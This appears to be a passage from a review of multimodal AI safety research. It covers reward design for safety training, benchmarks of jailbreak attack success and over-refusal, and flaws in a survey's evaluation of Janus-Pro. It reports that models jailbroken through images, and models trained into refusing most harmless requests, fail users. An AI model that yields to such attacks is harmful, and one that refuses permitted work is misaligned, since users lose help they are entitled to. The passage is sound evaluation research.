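Ye and colleagues called for better alignment between modalities and for reinforcement learning in safety fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning work soon appeared, partly because it was already under way. In March 2025, a month after the survey, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) published *Safe RLHF-V*, which introduced training data with answers ranked separately for helpfulness and safety. Their method maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm under a limit, and they report improvements of about 34% in both helpfulness and safety.

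Four of the survey's six authors followed its advice in *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, November 2025), which builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same request, eight in SafeGRPO, and a rule gives each answer a reward r. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. This requires no separate reward model, but the rule must be able to check the answer, which is harder for safety than for arithmetic.

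SafeGRPO makes safety checkable by having the model label its input before it answers. The model describes the image, tags the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then refuses or responds. About 3,000 training examples come with reference tags from GPT-5. The reward is

R = F × (0.5 × R_tag + 0.5 × R_behavior)

F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_tag is 0 if the tag for the image-text combination is wrong. If that tag is right, R_tag is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for correct image and text tags. R_behavior is 1 only if the combination tag is right and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

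Suppose the model tags the combination and the image correctly, gets the text tag wrong, and correctly refuses. R_tag is then 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. If the model had tagged the combination as safe and refused anyway, the reward would have been zero, because the rule gives no credit for a correct refusal that contradicts the model's own assessment. The rule can misclassify helpful answers as refusals, because it detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The reward also depends on another model's judgments of what is safe, although Rong and colleagues call the method self-rewarded.

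They tested it, ECSO, VLGuard training and Think-in-Safety on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Think-in-Safety trains a model on examples of reasoning about safety. In the table, the jailbreak score is the average safety rating out of 100 across three tests. Wrongful refusals are the share of harmless MOSSBench requests that were refused, and general ability is the average across five tests.

| Method | Jailbreak defense | Wrongful refusals (%) | General ability |
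|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.28 | 21.00 | 77.98 |
| VLGuard | 97.01 | 95.00 | 16.94 |
| ECSO | 95.68 | 26.33 | 78.04 |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.69 | 64.00 | 52.02 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.02 | 20.00 | 78.75 |

SafeGRPO was the only method that improved safety without increasing wrongful refusals. Its wrongful refusal rate on MOSSBench fell from 21% to 20%, a difference of three requests out of 300, which is too small to count as an improvement. Its safety rating on SIUO rose from 86.5 to 94.3, which suggests that the model learned something about harmful combinations.

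The collapse after VLGuard training is surprising because VLGuard had worked well on LLaVA. Rong and colleagues attribute it partly to broken answer formats and partly to overfitting on safety data. The scores support the explanation about formats. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 92% to 6%, far below what guessing on multiple-choice questions would achieve, so the model was probably refusing or giving answers that the scoring program could not read, and may not have forgotten the science. A reasoning model may also be easier to damage this way than LLaVA, because short safe responses teach it to skip its usual reasoning, though nobody has tested this directly.

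SafeGRPO's jailbreak scores deserve some caution. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the attacks came from fixed tests that weren't adapted to the newly trained model. Some training examples came from VLGuard, whose test set is one of the three jailbreak tests. The training data also included 300 harmful texts turned into images, much like those in FigStep, another of the three. SIUO is a fairer measure of whether the training generalizes.

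*SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) is a similar method, but it uses a learned reward model instead of fixed rules to score both the reasoning and the answer. If an answer is unsafe, the vision-language model has to explain what was wrong and try again, and GRPO then trains it on the explanation and the correction. The reward model can give credit for qualities that a rule cannot check, such as logical coherence, but its mistakes also become part of the training.

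### The cost in usefulness

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a safety score means little without a measure of what the model can still do. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured both on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that was already fairly safe. They first trained it with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Its average safety score rose only from 86.56 to 88.85, while its general score fell from 67.85 to 44.95.

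SafeRI tries to avoid this by intervening only when an answer starts to become unsafe. Before each new word, a small detector estimates the chance of this from the model's hidden state. If the estimate exceeds 80%, the detector switches on additional parameters that steer the model toward a safe continuation for at least the next eight words or word fragments. Otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. SafeRI had a safety score of 88.88 and a general score of 67.64. With the same additional parameters always on, safety was slightly higher at 89.41, but the general score fell to 60.44.

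The other results mostly fit this pattern. ECSO and JRS-Rem also act only on inputs or answers that look dangerous, and they preserve usefulness better than AdaShield and CMRM, which alter every request. SafeGRPO is an exception, since it changes the model permanently with no measured loss of usefulness. This is probably because its reward penalizes refusing safe requests as well as answering unsafe ones, so the model cannot raise its score by refusing more.

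Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind, Not Weak* that defenses look much weaker against attackers who can switch to whichever attack works. Defenders can reply that layered defenses still make attacks harder, because an attacker has to get past every layer. Combining different kinds of defense did help most in that study, but it also led to many more refusals of harmless requests.

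## Safety benchmarks and the survey's test of Janus-Pro

Most results on attacks and defenses are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test inputs that draw an answer judged unsafe. A lower ASR means a safer model. The refusal rate is the share of inputs that the model declines to answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither unsafe nor refusals. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, tested 12 early models and found that some looked safe only because they misread the text in an image or described the picture instead of answering. The open model IDEFICS, for instance, often produced irrelevant text. None of the 12 combined a low ASR with a high refusal rate.

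### Judging the answers

Both rates depend on who or what judges the answers, and Ye and colleagues describe four options. Keyword matching, which SafeGRPO uses to detect refusals, takes little compute, but it misses refusals that don't use the listed words and can count an apology followed by instructions as a refusal. Human judges understand context, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. Trained classifiers such as Llama Guard handle varied wording better than keyword lists do, but they struggle with kinds of harm missing from their training data. A general model such as GPT-4, given written instructions for judging, works for almost any topic but adds its own biases and errors.

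In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4V's safety verdicts with people's. The verdicts matched 82% of the time on average, ranging from 75% to 88% depending on which model had written the answers. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people rated about 78% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers unsafe, and two judges who gave that share of unsafe verdicts at random would agree about 66% of the time. GPT-4V also tended to be stricter than people, since it counted an answer as unsafe if any part was, even when the answer included a warning.

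A panel of judges may do better. In *SafeBench*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) had five small open models judge each answer separately, read one another's reasons, and then vote. The panel's agreement with human volunteers was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the panel judged answers to openly harmful requests, and such answers are probably easier to assess than the answers in Wang and colleagues' test, where the harm depends on how an image and a text combine.

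ASR also ignores severity. If one model gives full instructions for a weapon and another only names a book on the subject, both answers can count as successful attacks. SafeBench's Safety Risk Index is meant to separate such cases, but Ye and colleagues define it inconsistently. They write that a more dangerous answer receives a higher score and that a higher index means a safer model. The inconsistency comes from the SafeBench paper, which shares an author, Dacheng Tao, with the survey. In it, Ying and colleagues average a "threat response score" from 0 to 5 and state that higher is safer, but the arrows in their results table, read in the usual way, indicate that lower is safer. Their results show that a higher index means a safer model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 0.7% and scored 99.3. Ying and colleagues must therefore either have reversed the scores in a step that their formula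 omits or have asked the judges to score safety instead of threat.

Ye and colleagues also contradict themselves on the Attack Success Degree, a scale from 0 to 3 from the MLLMGuard benchmark. A score of 0 means that the model recognized the danger and responded safely, and 1 means that its response was harmless but showed no sign that it had recognized the danger. Their text gives a 3 to a model that warns of the danger and then helps anyway, and a 2 to one that simply helps. Their table swaps these two scores. Either order is defensible, since a warning may make an answer less harmful but also shows that the model recognized the danger. The choice changes a model's average score but not its Perfect Answer Rate, which counts only the zeros.

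### What the main benchmarks test

MM-SafetyBench comes from the same group as the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and pick out the key phrase in each. They then made three images per question: a picture of the phrase generated by Stable Diffusion, the phrase as text, and both together. This gave 5,040 question-image pairs. The typed question refers to whatever the image shows without naming it. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate was 41% with the original questions and no image, 45% with generated pictures, 72% with text images, and 72% with both. On illegal activity alone, the rate rose from 5% without an image to 79% with text images.

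The averages combine different kinds of failure. In eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, an answer is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In two political scenarios, the model must not express an opinion. In the three on legal, financial and health advice, it must state that it is not qualified and warn of the risks. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed 92% of the financial questions even without an image, so a high average may partly reflect missing disclaimers.

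SIUO, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses everyday situations in which a harmless request and a harmless image are risky together. For example, a user asks for fishing tips with a photo of a river that has a "No Fishing" sign, or asks for encouragement to go to a new world with a photo of the view from a rooftop. The main set has only 167 handmade pairs because such pairs are hard to make. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write more from 2,000 images, only 102 usable questions remained after review. They scored answers for effectiveness as well as safety, so a bare refusal to the person on the roof would count as safe but not effective. Only three of the 15 models they tested gave safe answers more than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so 53% of the time.

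In many other benchmarks, the typed question already reveals what is dangerous in the image, a flaw that the makers of VLSBench call visual leakage. A model can then refuse without looking at the image, so the test measures safety training on text. This may inflate the scores of defenses that work mainly through text. VLSBench pairs about 2,400 harmless questions with risky images, and it proved difficult for both open and commercial models. Its makers conclude that text-based safety training is enough when the question reveals the danger, but that training on images and text together is more promising when it doesn't. MM-SafetyBench and SIUO mostly avoid the problem because their typed questions don't state the harm.

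None of these benchmarks can detect a model that refuses too much. MOSSBench tests for this with 300 harmless requests whose images might alarm a model, so a lower refusal rate is better. Ye and colleagues report that models with more safety training tended to be more oversensitive. In the SafeGRPO comparison, VLGuard training made the model extremely oversensitive. Some benchmarks test both for refusing harmless requests and for answering harmful ones. MSSBench has 1,820 pairs, half safe and half unsafe, and *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) adds a set of harmless items to pairs that are dangerous only in combination.

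### Janus-Pro on SIUO

Ye and colleagues used SIUO and MM-SafetyBench to test Janus-Pro-7B, which both interprets and generates images. On SIUO's open questions its ASR was 84.43%, the worst of the 12 models in their table, compared with 78.44% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They write that it "significantly lags" behind LLaVA, but the difference is only ten answers, 141 against 131 out of 167. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n items, the standard error of the difference is

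√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.131 + 0.169) / 167] ≈ 0.042

The gap of 6.0 percentage points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, less than the two or so that researchers usually require. (The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison would be more precise, but Ye and colleagues give only totals.)

The two models also had different judges. The scores for the other 11 models match the human ratings published by Wang and colleagues, converted from safe to unsafe rates. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Janus-Pro and then reviewed the results by hand. If GPT-4o is as strict as GPT-4V was, that strictness could explain part of the gap, unless the manual review corrected for it.

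SIUO also has a multiple-choice version, with one safe answer and three unsafe ones. Janus-Pro picked an unsafe answer 73.06% of the time, the second-worst result of the 12. It chose the safe answer 26.94% of the time, barely more often than random choice, which gets 24.95%. Ye and colleagues nonetheless call the result competitive and suggest that the model is better suited to structured tasks. The lower ASR in multiple choice doesn't show that the model is safer, because guessing among four options gives an ASR of about 75%.

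### Janus-Pro on MM-SafetyBench

For MM-SafetyBench, Ye and colleagues again tested only Janus-Pro and copied the LLaVA figures from the original paper, which used GPT-4 as the judge. They copied the figures correctly but made mistakes in discussing them. They compare Janus-Pro's 36.08% on illegal activity with 25.77% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 25.77% is the 13B model's score, and the 7B model scored 22.68%. They also list privacy among the topics on which Janus-Pro improved, but it did worse than both LLaVA models on privacy with all three kinds of image. With combined images it reached 86%, compared with 51% and 65% for the LLaVA models.

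A more serious problem is that the LLaVA models' averages are plain means of the 13 scenarios, but Janus-Pro's are not. Janus-Pro's printed averages are 46.07% for generated pictures, 78.09% for text and 79.94% for both, while the plain means of its scenario results are 44.4%, 77.2% and 79.4%. Ye and colleagues probably averaged over all questions, which gives scenarios with more questions more weight. That method gives exactly 79.94% for both and comes close to the other two printed averages.

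This reverses one of the comparisons. On plain means, Janus-Pro is slightly safer than both LLaVA models with generated pictures. It is also safer than LLaVA-1.5-7B if both averages are weighted by question, at about 46.3% against 47.9%. The table below gives plain means of the ASR, in percent, and separates the eight scenarios about harmful content from the five about politics and professional advice.

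| Images | Scenarios | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | All 13 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| | Harmful content | 16.1 | 16.1 | 21.5 |
| | Politics and advice | 92.2 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Text | All 13 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| | Harmful content | 55.2 | 56.1 | 70.0 |
| | Politics and advice | 97.6 | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| Both | All 13 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
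| | Harmful content | 55.6 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| | Politics and advice | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

Janus-Pro's small advantage with generated pictures comes entirely from politics and professional advice. It did worse on harmful content with every kind of image, and pornography was the only one of the eight harmful-content scenarios where it beat both LLaVA models with any kind of image. With text in the image, the gap on harmful content is about 14 points. The eight scenarios have 972 questions in total, so the standard error of the difference is about two points. The change of judge could account for some of the gap, but as evidence that Janus-Pro was less safe, this is much better than the SIUO result.

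The better results on politics are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues suggest that these topics suit the way Janus-Pro generates text. But a model also passes the political questions if it misunderstands them and describes the picture. Ye and colleagues did not report refusal rates, which would have helped to show whether Janus-Pro was holding back or had misunderstood.

### Does combining image understanding and generation harm safety?

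Janus-Pro has separate encoders for the images it interprets and those it generates, but a single network processes both. Ye and colleagues conjecture that this design made the model less safe. They also suggest that DeepSeek may not have given the model any specific safety training, or that the underlying language model may be weak on safety.

The survey's test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because LLaVA-1.5 and Janus-Pro differ in their language models and training data as well as in whether they generate images. A proper test would train two models from the same language model on the same safety data, and teach only one of them to generate images. A simpler explanation for Janus-Pro's poor results on text images may be that it reads text better than the LLaVA models and so understands more of the harmful requests.

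Later work on such unified models gives the conjecture some support. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) tested them on four kinds of question answering and three kinds of generation, and found them less safe overall than models that specialize in one or the other. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (March 2026) argues that the coupling between understanding and generation itself undermines safety. But unified models, many of which are recent and experimental, could also be less safe because their developers spent less effort on safety training.

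The clearest case for a structural cause is in image generation, which Ye and colleagues did not test. According to *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, open unified models often generate images through a separate pipeline, which makes it hard for them to refuse an unsafe request. Such a model may detect that a request is harmful and still have no way to refuse it. This doesn't explain why a unified model would answer harmful questions in text. The effect may also depend on the model's design, since *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes models that generate images and text piece by piece, as Janus-Pro does, from those that gradually refine a whole output and those that combine the two methods.

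### The call for common benchmarks

In early 2025, Ye and colleagues knew of only one benchmark, MMJ-Bench, that tested attacks and defenses against each other under the same conditions. It tests six attacks, including FigStep and the images from MM-SafetyBench, against four defenses, including VLGuard and AdaShield. No model resisted every attack, and no defense achieved the best balance of safety and usefulness on all models. Ye and colleagues called for larger, open-source frameworks that would also measure computing power used, response times and resistance to attackers who adapt.

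This has partly happened. *OmniSafeBench-MM*, released in December 2025, includes 13 attacks, 15 defenses, and test requests in 50 categories. It works with both open and commercial models, and researchers can add new methods. It scores each answer on how harmful it is, how well it serves the attacker's aim, and how detailed it is. This improves on ASR alone, because a harmful but vague answer may be of little use to an attacker. The scores cover only the content of answers, not the costs that Ye and colleagues also wanted to compare.

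Other researchers have started to use its scoring. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues applied it to their own test set, SceneSafetyBench, which pairs photos of an activity with harmless-sounding questions and only implies the harmful purpose. The ASR was 66.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Five open models ranged from 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 72.3% for GLM-4.1V-9B, so the commercial models had no clear advantage. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and 3 out of 5 on the other two scales. The harmfulness threshold is low, and a stricter one would reduce the rates. The 375 test items show only 75 scenes, each in five visual styles, so small differences between models mean little.

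Newer benchmarks include *MMJailBench* (2026), which tests jailbreaks, and *Omni-UBench* (2026), which uses 22 attack variants and harmless requests to test the separate models that filter harmful content. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) fills a real gap with 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages, grouped by whether the image or the text carries most of the risk. Risky images were more of a problem in languages with plenty of training data, and risky text was more of a problem in the others. Larger and newer Qwen models were safer overall, but they improved more in the languages with plenty of training data, which widened the gap between languages when the risk was in the text.

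Even results for the same model are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, when shown an unrelated photo, gave unsafe answers to about 5% of questions on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech. The CMRM study, which also added pictures the questions did not need, found a rate more than ten times as high for the 7B version. Results on the same test set can also be hard to compare. On SIUO, Xiao and colleagues reported the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses that were unsafe, while Rong and colleagues reported an average safety rating for its reasoning version, so we cannot tell from these scores how much safer, if at all, the reasoning version is.
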